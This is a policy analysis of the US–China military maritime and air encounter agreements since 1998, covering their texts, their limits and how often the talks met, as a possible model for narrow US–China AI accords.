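# US–China Maritime and Air Encounter Agreements as Models for Narrow AI Accords

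## What the agreements are and what question they raise about AI

Since 1998 the United States and China have made four arrangements meant to prevent collisions and more serious incidents when their warships and military aircraft meet in the western Pacific. The arrangements do not limit what weapons either side may own or where it may send them, and they provide for no inspectors. They also do not settle the dispute that brings the ships and aircraft together, which is over what the US military may do in the waters off China.

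This record is relevant to any effort to reach a US–China agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Washington and Beijing could try for an ambitious treaty that restricts what each may build and gives each some way of checking on the other. Or they could follow the model of the maritime and air agreements and settle only whom to call, what to report and how to behave when something goes wrong. The question is whether these narrower AI measures would hold up better than the treaty. The idea of extending military contacts to AI dates back to at least 2021, when the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* noted that some policymakers and observers wanted the two militaries to hold exchanges on AI, as well as on space and cyber operations.

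Whether an agreement "holds up" depends on whether that means it lasts or it works. It may last for decades because it works, or because it demands so little that nobody gains by leaving it.

The four instruments are these:

- January 1998: the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), between the two defence ministries, set up regular talks on safety at sea and in the air.
- April 2014: the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which the navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium adopted at a meeting in Qingdao, gives ships that come upon each other a common set of signals and safety procedures.
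- November 2014: the Rules of Behavior memorandum, again between the two ministries, covers how ships should act when they meet, and since September 2015 how aircraft should.
- November 2014: the Notification memorandum is for telling each other about major military activities, such as exercises and changes of policy.

### The dispute over the waters off China

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has special rights over fish, oil and other resources in an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) that reaches up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Its territorial sea, where it is sovereign, stops at 12 nautical miles. US reconnaissance aircraft and survey ships work between those two limits off China's coast, and China wants them to leave.

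The argument is over military activity near China's coast and has little to do with merchant shipping. Odell (2021) points out that Beijing has never claimed a right to interfere with commercial traffic through the South China Sea and has never interfered with it.

In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012) sets out the American legal case. He is a retired US Navy captain who worked in the Pentagon while it was negotiating the 1998 agreement, and he writes as an advocate. Article 56 of the convention gives the coastal state rights over resources, the marine environment and marine scientific research in its EEZ. He argues that ships and aircraft may do anything else there that they may do on the high seas, including gathering intelligence. The convention restricts peacetime intelligence collection only in its article on ships passing through the territorial sea. Pedrozo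 also cites Tommy Koh, who presided over the conference that wrote the convention. Koh's recollection helps the American side, though less than Pedrozo suggests. Koh said the negotiators generally understood that a state could conduct military activities in another's EEZ, but he conceded that the text is not clear on this.

China's case starts from that silence. The convention reserves the seas for "peaceful purposes", and Beijing holds that spying on a country from just off its coast is a hostile act and therefore not peaceful. It also argues that the flights and surveys damage its security and its rights in the zone. In explaining this position, Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, stress that foreign powers intervened in China throughout the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, often from the sea, and that much of the country's economic growth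 has since taken place on the coast. Chinese commentators have also charged the United States with hypocrisy, asking how its position off China's coast is consistent with the air defence identification zone it keeps off its own, where it expects approaching aircraft to identify themselves.

Redden and Saunders find that China is one of only a handful of countries that do not treat the EEZ as international waters and airspace. China's own practice has also weakened its legal argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014), the Chinese navy operated in the American EEZs around Hawaii and Guam in 2012 without asking permission, and in 2014 it sent an intelligence ship to waters off Hawaii during an exercise it was attending as a guest. The United States, however, has never joined the convention whose articles it cites.

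Neither side expects to persuade the other, so they contest the matter through close encounters between their ships and aircraft. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its crew for eleven days.

Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, considers that an accident, because neither pilot took off that morning meaning to cause a crisis and accidents happen in demanding flying. Redden and Saunders think the pattern is more deliberate. In their view, China harasses US ships and aircraft to make the missions riskier, hoping Washington will cut them back. They describe this with the strategist Thomas Schelling's phrase, the "threat that leaves something to chance". They quote a Chinese officer who told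 Americans in a dialogue that his side did value its people's safety, but that national security came first.

These views are compatible, because a government can deliberately create a risk of collision without wanting one to happen. The rules and signals in a safety agreement help two crews who both want to avoid a collision but might misread each other. They help much less when one government has decided that some danger is useful to it.

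### How the 1998 agreement came about

In late October 1994, the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* met a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine in the Yellow Sea. The carrier's aircraft dropped sonar buoys to track the submarine, and China scrambled fighters in response. The encounter lasted about three days, and neither side fired. According to a Los Angeles Times report carried in The Moscow Times' *China's Blue-Water Navy Aggressive and Growing*, China later warned through a US military official in Beijing that its orders next time would be to shoot to kill.

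Accounts of what the submarine was doing vary. The Washington Times (2006) reported that it was shadowing the carrier group and that American aircraft then chased it to within three miles of the Chinese coast. If that is correct, the chase ended well inside China's territorial sea. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Strategy of Sea Denial*, the submarine was simply returning to port. The article's most relevant detail for what followed is that neither the submarine's captain nor, apparently, his superiors ashore knew how to respond. The Chinese navy lacked the decades of experience that had taught American and Soviet crews what to expect when they tracked each other like this.

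The timing was also awkward because US Defense Secretary William Perry had been in Beijing less than two weeks earlier to improve military cooperation, according to Deseret News' *U.S. Carrier Clashed with Chinese N-Sub* (1994). Joseph Nye, then a senior Pentagon official, soon spoke of informal maritime talks with China focused on avoiding accidents. He reasoned that China's forces would operate farther from home as they grew, so the two sides should learn each other's procedures beforehand, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Expanding Military Exchanges With China*.

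A larger scare, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, came between the *Kitty Hawk* encounter and the agreement, so the encounter alone does not explain the agreement. In December 1997, a Chinese naval officer asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, the US commander in the Pacific, what had been on his mind during the crisis. Prueher answered that he remembered wishing he had the officer's telephone number. The two sides initialled the agreement that month, and Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Chi Haotian signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998.

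In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) on how their warships and military aircraft should behave near each other. During the US talks with China, some people called for a similar agreement. The parties avoided the INCSEA name, and sources differ on who objected to it.

Accounts differ on which country objected to an incidents-at-sea agreement (INCSEA). A U.S. Naval Institute article by a consultant to the US delegation attributes the agreement's title to the delegation's wish to avoid the words "incidents at sea", because their Cold War connotations did not suit the relationship it wanted with China. Randy Schriver, a former US official, gave the same explanation. Pedrozo also recalls that State and Defense Department policymakers rejected calls for an INCSEA with China, then and later. But U.S. Pacific Command's *US, China Agree on Military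 Protocols* (2014), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that China had long opposed any agreement on military encounters because it would imply that the two countries were adversaries, as the Americans and Soviets had been.

Both accounts may well be true. The American one is stronger evidence for the wording of the 1998 title because it comes from people close to the talks, while the Chinese one is a newspaper's summary of a general attitude, written sixteen years later. Pedrozo gives a further American motive, unrelated to names. He argues that in any such negotiation China would press for minimum distances between the two sides' forces, as the Soviets had tried to do, and would use them to push American surveillance out of the EEZ altogether. He was writing in 2012 about a possible future agreement, so this is weak evidence of what officials thought in 1998, but it does show how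 hard it was to write detailed rules without touching the legal dispute.

The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* sets up meetings but contains no rules of conduct. The Congressional Research Service described it in 2014 as an arrangement "to talk about talking". Redden and Saunders found that the Americans wanted the talks to produce practical procedures that would keep crews apart, while the Chinese wanted a place to raise wider political and military questions.

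Actual rules took another sixteen years. The Western Pacific navies had an early version of CUES in 2000, but China's navy was still blocking its adoption in 2012. At their summit in June 2013, Xi Jinping proposed to Barack Obama that they set up working groups on notification and on rules of behaviour. China's navy hosted the meeting that adopted CUES in April 2014, and the working groups wrote both memoranda in five sessions between July and November that year. U.S. Pacific Command explains the change by saying that each side had accepted that it could not reconcile its reading of the law with the other's, and that it could not let an unintended clash wreck the relationship. The Rules of Behavior memorandum therefore leaves each side's view of military activity in the EEZ unchanged. What most attracts people who hope for narrow AI accords is that the parties got their rules without first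 agreeing on who was right.

### Terms

A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of misreading or accident between rivals without limiting their weapons. Griffiths, a former Canadian naval officer, distinguishes it from arms control because it deals with intentions, which can't be counted the way military capabilities can. He also cites the Canadian scholar James Macintosh's warning that governments focus too much on producing a "measure" and too little on the process of dealing with each other, which is what changes a relationship.

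Verification means inspection, monitoring or data exchange by which one party checks that another is keeping its commitments. A treaty that limits weapons usually needs it, because a side that cheats in secret may gain a decisive advantage. The encounter agreements don't require verification, though the Notification memorandum provides for voluntary observation of each other's exercises. The lack of verification matters less at sea than it otherwise might, because a ship's crew knows when another vessel has cut across its path, even if the two crews may dispute who was at fault.

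A non-binding commitment is a political agreement between governments that creates no obligation under international law. CUES and both 2014 memoranda are non-binding. Only the MMCA has legal force, and the U.S. Department of State printed it in the official series of treaties and other international acts, in *Maritime matters, military safety* (1998). However, the MMCA obliges the parties only to hold meetings, funds permitting, while the rules for how captains should act are in the voluntary texts.

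An article in The Diplomat (2015) argued that Washington should press for a binding agreement, because leaders know that breaking one damages their government's reputation and their nation's honour. The U.S. Naval Institute article instead criticises who signs the agreements. INCSEA was an accord between two governments, whereas the Chinese texts are accords between two defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contacts over other disputes, usually about Taiwan. On that view, the rank of the people who have committed themselves matters more than the legal form.

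### Survival, use and effect

When people call an agreement a success, they tend to conflate three separate tests: survival (whether it remains in place), use (whether the parties turn to it when it matters), and effect (whether it changes what they do).

The MMCA shows that an agreement can last and be used without helping in a crisis. It survived the 2001 collision without trouble, and the two sides discussed the collision at a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September, five months later. But during the crisis, Prueher, by then ambassador in Beijing, could not get the Foreign Ministry or the Chinese military to answer the telephone. Griffiths concludes that the agreement did nothing to prevent the collision or resolve the crisis.

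A channel can also go unused. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in February 2008 and tried it out that May on an uncontroversial subject, American relief flights after the Sichuan earthquake. In March 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* south of Hainan, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates told reporters that he had not used the line.

Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because behaviour can improve for reasons unrelated to an agreement, and partly because it can improve in one place and get worse in another. Pedrozo reports that the Chinese navy's part in harassing American ships fell markedly after 2001. Over the same years, vessels of China's oceanographic and fisheries agencies took over the harassment, and civilian trawlers and cargo ships joined in from 2009. None of these vessels belonged to the ministry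 that had signed the MMCA, and counting only clashes between the two navies would have made the agreement look like a success.

Another question is which effect to look for. UNCLOS Debate's *China and the U.S. should consider a new agreement to establish guidelines* points out that most meetings between American surveillance craft and Chinese forces are planned and expected, so the new accords might make them safer without making them rarer or friendlier. Greater safety would still be worth having, but after so many years it is surprisingly uncertain whether the agreements have achieved even that. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) was still discussing what a first step towards a systematic assessment of such mechanisms would look like.

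## What the texts ask of each side

The wording of the agreements is one reason it is unclear whether they have made anyone safer. Nobody can judge whether a captain or pilot followed an agreement without knowing what it required, and these four texts require less than their titles suggest.

### The 1998 agreement

In Article I of the MMCA, the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense agree to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations between their delegations. The consultations are meant to build a common understanding of what each side's ships and aircraft do when they operate in accordance with international law, including the principles "reflected in" the Law of the Sea convention. The words "reflected in" allowed the United States to sign without having joined the convention. Each government also thinks its own reading of the convention is right,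 so neither gave anything up by accepting the reference to it.

Article II provides for three kinds of meeting:

- Annual meetings last two to three days, and the two countries take turns to host them. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes foreign ministry staff and officers who work at sea.
- Working groups of specialists study subjects that the annual meeting has approved and report back to it.
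- Special meetings deal with "specific matters of concern" about either side's activities at sea.

Both sides must accept every agenda item, and a special meeting takes place only if both want one, so either government can decline to discuss an incident. The article lists possible subjects, such as search and rescue, communication between ships when they meet, and accident avoidance. But the parties "may" discuss these, among other things, which left room for the wider political questions that the Chinese side wanted to raise.

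The agreement doesn't define an incident either. SIPRI had to adapt a definition from the broader category of marine incidents. It covers any event short of a casualty that was directly connected with a naval ship's operations and endangered the ship or any person, or would have if nobody had corrected it. That definition includes near misses, but under the 1998 text the two delegations have to decide each time whether a near miss deserves a meeting.

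Articles III to VI are mostly administrative. The heads of delegation sign a summary of each annual meeting in both languages. They may release the summary, but the details of the talks stay between the parties, so outsiders can learn that a meeting took place without learning what anyone admitted. Each side pays its own expenses and helps the other's delegates with visas and customs. Article V matters more than it seems to, because it lets a party miss a meeting and remain within the agreement. A party that cannot take part, for lack of funds or any other reason, only has to notify the other in writing and need not propose another date.

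Under the last three articles, the parties can amend the agreement in writing, and they resolve disagreements about its meaning by consultation, with no court or arbitrator. Either party may terminate it with three months' written notice.

None of the MMCA's nine articles sets rules of conduct, so a captain who cut across another ship's bow after the signing might have broken the international collision regulations but not the MMCA.

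### CUES

According to *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014), New Zealand first proposed a code of conduct for the Pacific navies in 1994, and all 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium voted for the April 2014 version. A Japanese transcription, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), reproduces the main chapters in English with a translation.

The code is non-binding, so it does not override any treaty. A navy that decides to use it is invited, but not required, to inform the symposium's secretariat at the next convenient opportunity. If two navies disagree about an incident, the symposium will not arbitrate.

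Chinese officers have emphasized different aspects of CUES. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* reports that Vice Admiral Xu Hongmeng stressed on the sidelines of the Qingdao meeting that the code was voluntary. A month later, Zhao (2014), in *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety*, a presentation from China's National Defense University, promised that China would strictly abide by the code and expected the same of every other signatory. These positions are compatible, since a navy can voluntarily adopt a rule and then follow it strictly. Zhao also described three possible kinds of encounter at sea: both navies use the code, one uses it and gets no reply, or neither uses it. CUES is written for the first case, and a captain whose calls go unanswered can fall back only on the ordinary collision regulations.

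Much of the code restates those regulations, which date from 1972 and apply to warships as well as merchant ships. A ship should go slowly enough to stop before a collision. If it loses its steering or engines, it sounds at least six short blasts and hoists two black balls, or shows two red lights at night. A lone warship should keep out of the way of a formation or convoy, but the ships in formation must still be ready to avoid it.

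The advice to lone ships does not always favour the American side. *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines* (Marshall, 2014) reported that a Pentagon spokesman hoped the code would help prevent encounters like the one in December 2013, when the cruiser *Cowpens* took evasive action to avoid a Chinese warship. The *Cowpens* had been watching a Chinese aircraft carrier and its escorts, so the advice would have applied to it too.

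On the distance ships should keep from each other, the code names the nautical mile as its unit and then gives no figure. Instead, captains should consider:

- visibility
- the density of traffic, including fishing boats
- how well both ships manoeuvre
- wind, sea, current and nearby hazards
- the reliability of the ship's propulsion
- the crew's training
- how well they understand what the other ship intends.

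A fixed minimum distance would have made it much easier to decide afterwards who was at fault. It would also have let China hold American ships off at that distance, as Pedrozo feared. The list of factors avoids that problem, but a captain who wanted to crowd another ship could always claim to have weighed them all.

The chapter on communications is far more exact, which was possible because nobody's legal position depends on how the signals are defined. Radio is the first choice, on VHF channel 16 between ships, and crews speak English unless they agree otherwise. A captain who doesn't know another ship's name calls it "unknown station" and adds details such as its position, course and speed, so that its crew realise the call is for them. Each message gives the addressee, sender and text, in that order. Where possible, the text uses standard signals that the receiving crew can decode. In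 the code's time format, T2030 means that an action starts at 20:30 Universal Time, and 2130T means that it finishes at 21:30. The draft that gCaptain describes also had green, yellow and red flares for different situations.

Even so, the code creates no duty to talk. After the first contact, captains "may elect" to exchange their positions and intentions, but the code explicitly does not require it.

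CUES also lists acts that a prudent commander "might generally avoid":

- simulating an attack by aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar at another ship or aircraft
- firing signal rockets, weapons or other objects towards it, except in distress
- shining lights into its bridge or cockpit
- using a laser in a way that harms people or equipment
- performing aerobatics or simulated attacks near a ship.

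These are the most useful lines in the document for a captain who wants to know what will alarm the other side, but they do not prohibit anything. Odgaard's *Reducing Russia-NATO Tensions* contrasts CUES, which only suggests ways to communicate and recommends against certain acts, with the US–Soviet INCSEA of 1972, which regulated behaviour.

The code defines a "naval ship" as a warship, a naval auxiliary or a submarine, and its "naval aircraft" may be crewed or uncrewed. These definitions exclude coast guards, fisheries patrols and fishing boats. Ton (2017), in *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*, points out that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement craft.

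The code's geographic scope is also unclear. NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, takes it to cover naval vessels in the Western Pacific. Experts cited by MarineLink in October 2015 were unsure whether it applied in all waters or only in those that both sides recognise as international. The narrower reading would exclude some of the most likely places for trouble in the South China Sea, because China claims waters around islands it has built up there.

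The definition of an unplanned encounter leaves a less obvious gap. It covers ships or aircraft that meet "casually or unexpectedly", which excludes a fighter that takes off to intercept a reconnaissance aircraft. For planned contacts, CUES refers crews to whatever procedures their national authorities have agreed, and the United States and China had not agreed on any in April 2014.

### The Rules of Behavior memorandum

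Seven months later, the two countries agreed on a text whose title refers to "encounters" without the word "unplanned". The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) mostly lists rules that already existed. Both countries are parties to the collision regulations and to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, and both had signed the MMCA and helped to develop CUES. The preamble also records that China is a party to the Law of the Sea convention and that the United States observes the customary law reflected in it.

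An early analysis, The National Interest's *MOUs*, concluded that no American ship or aircrew would have to change its procedures, because the memorandum created no new rules. How much Chinese crews would have to change depended on how far they had been departing from rules Beijing had already accepted.

The memorandum's main text is short, and the detail is in annexes. Annex I, the terms of reference, contains the definitions and the rights and immunities of military craft. Zlomek, a US Coast Guard captain, shows in *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* that its wording is broader than that of CUES. It covers "military vessels" rather than naval ones, and the two sides agreed to translate the English "naval auxiliary" as "military auxiliary" in Chinese. Section V also allows other government agencies to adopt the rules if they consent in writing. Zlomek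 argues that the definitions already fit China's coast guard, which came under military command in 2018.

Annex II covers encounters between ships. It essentially applies the collision regulations and CUES between the two countries' forces, so a captain who knows CUES has little more to learn. It is clearer than CUES about where it applies. The National Interest interprets the memorandum as covering every maritime zone, including territorial seas, and notes that American and Chinese units were then meeting most often in the Arabian Gulf.

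Complaints go to the MMCA talks, which gave the 1998 forum something definite to discuss. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, officials at one such meeting reviewed the past year's unsafe incidents and assessed how the memorandum was working. A breach carries no penalty, and an article in The National Interest raised the question of whether either side would discipline an offender and tell the other what action it had taken. The consultations are confidential. Zlomek believes China would not have signed otherwise, but he regrets that secrecy keeps other countries in the region from learning how the rules work in practice.

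The negotiators ran out of time to cover aircraft before the November 2014 summit and committed to finishing an air annex in 2015. Mark Valencia, writing in The Diplomat, cites a report that the delay arose because China wanted the United States to stop all surveillance off the Chinese coast. China did not get this concession. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), which the two sides signed on 15 and 18 September, added Annex III on air-to-air encounters and some new terms to Annex I.

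Lawyers and regional specialists disagreed about whether Annex III was an advance. Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, thought that it broke new ground by setting rules between the military aircraft of different countries. Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, thought that it did harm. They argue that customary law already requires military pilots to fly with "due regard" for other aircraft, so a text saying that pilots "should" follow the Chicago Convention turns a duty into a suggestion. In their view, China knew its obligations and chose to ignore them, and repeating them in weaker language makes it easier for China's lawyers to defend its conduct.

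Glaser is more accurate about the content. The Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft, and a general duty of due regard does not specify what language to use on the radio or how fast to approach another aircraft. A non-binding annex also cannot repeal customary law.

Kraska and Pedrozo's stronger complaint about balance is that Annex III also requires the intercepted aircraft to avoid reckless manoeuvres. In 2001 China accused the slow, four-engined EP-3 of turning into its fighter. After another collision, Beijing could make the same accusation and cite a text that Washington had signed.

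### The Notification memorandum

The annexes to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014) don't provide for either side to tell the other before it moves forces or tests weapons, although a reader might expect that from the title.

Under Annex I, each side intends to brief the other on its defence white papers, strategy publications and policy announcements, and may do so before or at the same time as it publishes them. Either side can ask to meet the principal authors. These exchanges have some value when a new doctrine is ambiguous, but most of the information is about to become public anyway.

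Under Annex II, each side may invite the other to observe its exercises. The invitation should go out at least eight weeks ahead, and the guest accepts or declines in writing. The host decides what the observers will see. If a third country is co-hosting, it has to consent. The annex is meant to show growing openness in a "concrete and measurable manner", but it sets no number of invitations and no minimum level of access.

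According to the 2014 account from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the White House's priorities for further work were air-to-air rules and a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. They adopted the air-to-air rules within a year, in an annex of September 2015. The other annex from that month covered telephone calls in a crisis, and missile launches remained outside the memorandum.

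That crisis annex concerns the defence telephone link, which had existed since 2008. Under the text that the U.S. Department of Defense signed, the two sides should discuss the circumstances of "all proposed calls" at their annual assessment meeting, with the aim of using the link more regularly. The word "proposed" is useful because it covers calls that one side requested but that never took place. China's failure to answer the telephone in 2001 would have been on the agenda. A yearly review comes too late to help during a crisis, but it does make officials explain to each other why calls went unanswered.

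The memorandum has the most developed review procedure of the four. A working group of colonels or their civilian equivalents meets every year just before the two ministries' policy talks. At least two weeks before the meeting, the sides exchange lists of the notifications they have made, and at the meeting they write a joint assessment. They should not share the contents of notifications with anyone else without written approval. Support for the memorandum is voluntary and has no end date, and either side can discontinue it by written notice, without the MMCA's three-month wait.

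### A fighter meets a patrol aircraft

Suppose that an American P-8 patrol aircraft is flying a surveillance route 130 miles east of Hainan and a Chinese fighter comes up to intercept it. Pulling together what Glaser, Valencia, and Kraska and Pedrozo report of Annex III, the encounter should go like this:

1. **Before the flight.** If China is holding a dangerous exercise nearby, it should announce a warning area. The American crew should not interfere with the exercise, but they keep their freedom to fly through the area.
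2. **The approach.** The fighter pilot keeps his closing speed under control and maintains a safe separation. The American pilot avoids reckless manoeuvres.
3. **First contact.** The crews identify themselves and explain how they intend to manoeuvre, in English and on an international air distress frequency.
4. **Flying near each other.** The fighter pilot leaves the P-8 room to manoeuvre safely. He performs no aerobatics and does not use a laser in a way that could injure the crew. Both crews refrain from uncivil language and unfriendly gestures.
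5. **Afterwards.** Either government can raise the encounter in the MMCA talks. If it has turned into a crisis, they have the telephone link.

The texts do not give an aircraft damaged in a collision the right to land. Glaser noticed this omission fourteen years after a US EP-3 collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan.

The wording leaves aircrews a choice at nearly every step. The annex encourages them to talk to each other but explicitly does not require it. "Safe separation" depends on the circumstances, and each side determines it under its own national rules. Glaser worries about leaving such split-second decisions to Chinese fighter pilots, who often lack experience.

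The broadest exception is that the parties follow the rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". The United States could use this exception too. Glaser gives the example of an American bomber that crosses China's air defence identification zone in the East China Sea to assert its right to do so. Its crew would probably not answer a Chinese interceptor. But the exception is more damaging on the Chinese side. If a Chinese fighter pilot's mission is to make surveillance flights feel dangerous, as Redden and Saunders believe it sometimes is, then keeping a comfortable distance is incompatible with the mission.

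An intercept in August 2014, a year before the annex, shows what the annex's wording can and cannot cover. According to the Pentagon's account, quoted in The National Interest, a Chinese fighter passed directly beneath a P-8 three times, once with only 50 to 100 feet between them. It crossed the P-8's nose with its belly towards the American crew, so that its pilot could not see them. It then flew alongside with the wingtips within 20 feet of each other, before rolling over the top of the P-8 45 feet away.

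The roll was aerobatics and plainly contrary to the annex. The pass across the nose would also be hard to defend, since it limited what the P-8 could safely do. Flying alongside at 20 feet was probably the most dangerous part to sustain, but a Chinese officer could defend it most easily, by saying that his pilot judged the separation safe. Because the annex sets no minimum distance, the two sides can argue indefinitely about how close is too close. In an intercept on 15 September 2015, the date of the annex's first signature, a fighter came within 500 feet. Glaser counts that intercept as unsafe, but nothing in the annex settles whether it was.

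### Why the agreements cost so little

| | MMCA | CUES | Rules of Behavior memorandum | Notification memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal status** | Binding | Non-binding | Non-binding | Non-binding |
| **Who agreed to it** | The two defence ministries | 21 navies | The two defence ministries | The two defence ministries |
| **Duties** | Hold meetings, funds permitting | Use common signals, keep a safe speed and distance, avoid provocative acts | Apply the collision rules and CUES to each other; follow the air-to-air rules | Give policy briefings, invite exercise observers, review crisis calls |
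| **Review** | Annual meeting | Symposium considers proposed amendments | MMCA talks | Annual working group |
| **Exit** | Three months after written notice | Voluntary, so a navy can stop using it | Voluntary, so either side can stop | Written notice, with no waiting period |
| **Verification** | None | None | None | None, though observers may attend exercises by invitation |

Several features of the drafting keep the demands on each side small. The most important is that the rules of conduct were mostly in force already. Mariners had spent decades working out what a safe speed is and what two black balls mean, and both governments had accepted the results. The negotiators had only to agree that these rules applied between their two militaries. This matters most for anyone who wants to copy the model for AI, because two AI developers have nothing as settled as the collision regulations to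 borrow. They would have to write the rules and agree to follow them at the same time.

The agreements are also between navies and defence ministries. No legislature had to approve them, and professional officers could write them in a vocabulary they largely shared. The drawback is that the agreements do not cover anything outside the ministries' control, such as a civilian trawler.

Annexes allowed the negotiators to sign what was ready and add the rest later. The two governments could announce a memorandum at the 2014 summit even though its rules for air encounters, which were the more dangerous ones, were unfinished. But any addition needs both sides' consent, so either side can indefinitely block a subject it dislikes.

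Finally, the drafters set sovereignty aside in the air rules, as they had already done over the EEZ. Under a single sentence in Annex III, neither side should interfere with activities in a warning area the other has declared, but all military aircraft keep their freedom of overflight. China can read the first half as support for keeping the Americans out of its exercise areas, and the United States can read the second as permission to fly through them. Valencia concludes that this leaves the two sides where they started. He is right about the law, but the P-8's crew and the fighter pilot at least share a radio frequency and a language.

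## How often the talks stopped and restarted

The rules leave so much to the judgement of captains and pilots that the two militaries have to argue about a close pass afterwards, in the talks under the MMCA, and they can do so only if the talks take place. The dates of the talks are also the most direct test of whether the agreement has survived and been used, because it obliges the parties only to meet.

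### The meetings since 1998

The Congressional Research Service's chronology of military contacts covers the talks up to September 2014. Later dates come mostly from the two militaries' announcements. U.S. Pacific Command (2017) announced a working group in Qingdao that May, and U.S. Pacific Command's *USPACOM Representatives Work with Chinese Counterparts* (2017) describes a fuller session in Honolulu in November. An appendix to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) lists a working group in May 2020. In the table, "plenary" means the annual meeting that an admiral or general leads.

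| Year | Meetings under the MMCA | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Plenary, Beijing, 14–15 July; talks near San Diego, 9–11 December | |
| 1999 | Working group, Qingdao, May | China suspends military contacts after NATO bombs its Belgrade embassy on 7 May |
| 2000 | Working group, March; plenary, Hawaii, 28 May–3 June; working group, December | |
| 2001 | Special meeting, Guam, 14–15 September; working group, Beijing, 5–7 December | Washington restricts contacts after the April collision |
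| 2002 | Plenary, Shanghai, 10–12 April; meeting, Hawaii, 6–8 August; working group, Qingdao, 4–6 December | |
| 2003 | Plenary, Hawaii, 9–11 April; working group, Hawaii, 19–21 August | |
| 2004 | Working group, Shanghai, 9–11 March | |
| 2005 | Annual meeting, Qingdao, 7–8 July | |
| 2006 | Plenary and working group, Hawaii, 7–11 August | |
| 2007 | None | Doubts about the talks' status and value |
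| 2008 | Plenary, Qingdao, 25–26 February | China suspends some exchanges in October over arms sales to Taiwan |
| 2009 | Special meeting, Beijing, 26–27 August | |
| 2010 | Plenary, Honolulu, 14–15 October | China suspends exchanges after a January notice of arms sales to Taiwan |
| 2011 | Working group, Qingdao, 25–26 August | |
| 2012 | Working group, Honolulu, 13–14 June; plenary, Qingdao, 27–28 September | |
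| 2013 | Working group, Zhanjiang, 6–8 May; working group and plenary, Honolulu, 19–23 August | |
| 2014 | Meeting, Beijing, 30 September | |
| 2015–16 | Unconfirmed | |
| 2017 | Working group, Qingdao, 9–10 May; working group and plenary, Honolulu, 15–17 November | |
| 2018–19 | Unconfirmed | China limits military ties in 2018 over an arms sale to Taiwan and US sanctions |
| 2020 | Working group, May | China does not attend the December session |
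| 2021 | Working group and annual session, by video, 14–16 December | |
| 2022 | None | China suspends the talks in August |
| 2023 | None | Suspension continues |
| 2024 | Working group, Honolulu, 3–4 April; working group and plenary, Qingdao, 6–8 November | |
| 2025 | Working group, April; working group and plenary, Honolulu, 18–20 November | |
| 2026 | Working group, Hawaii, 28–29 May; working group and annual session, Shanghai, 18–20 November | |

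The two sides met in at least 22 of the 29 calendar years from 1998 to 2026, or 76 per cent. If they also met in all four unconfirmed years, the share is 90 per cent. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since U.S. Pacific Command already called the working group "semiannual" in May 2017.

This count is generous because it includes years, such as 2011, when only a working group led by navy captains met. By the agreement's own standard of an annual meeting, at least 15 and at most 20 years qualify, or 52 to 69 per cent. The two sides fell behind early. The agreement was in its fifth year by April 2002, but a Pentagon release from that month, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002), describes that month's session in Shanghai as the third annual meeting.

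The longest confirmed gap between talks ran from 16 December 2021 to 3 April 2024, a little over 27 months. Two other gaps, from September 2014 to May 2017 and from November 2017 to May 2020, would be longer if no talks took place in the unconfirmed years.

Most of the political suspensions had little visible effect on the number of meetings. China broke off exchanges in October 2008 and again in early 2010, yet the two sides held a session under the agreement in both years 2009 and 2010. After the 2001 collision, Washington cut back contacts, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved them case by case. The maritime talks resumed that September. The more senior Defense Consultative Talks, which dealt with policy, did not resume until December 2002. By then the maritime specialists had met five times. Talks about safety at sea seem to have been easier to restart than broader talks.

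### Arguments over the agenda

The two sides had disagreed for some time about the purpose of the talks when 2007 passed without a meeting, a gap that no single crisis explains. In early 2005 they had opened a separate policy dialogue so that the argument about American surveillance would stop blocking discussion of safety, but this didn't settle the disagreement. When the talks resumed in February 2008, the Chinese delegation wanted to amend the agreement, and the Americans opposed its proposals to use the talks to discuss policy differences and plan naval exercises. In December 2009, China again proposed changing the charter.

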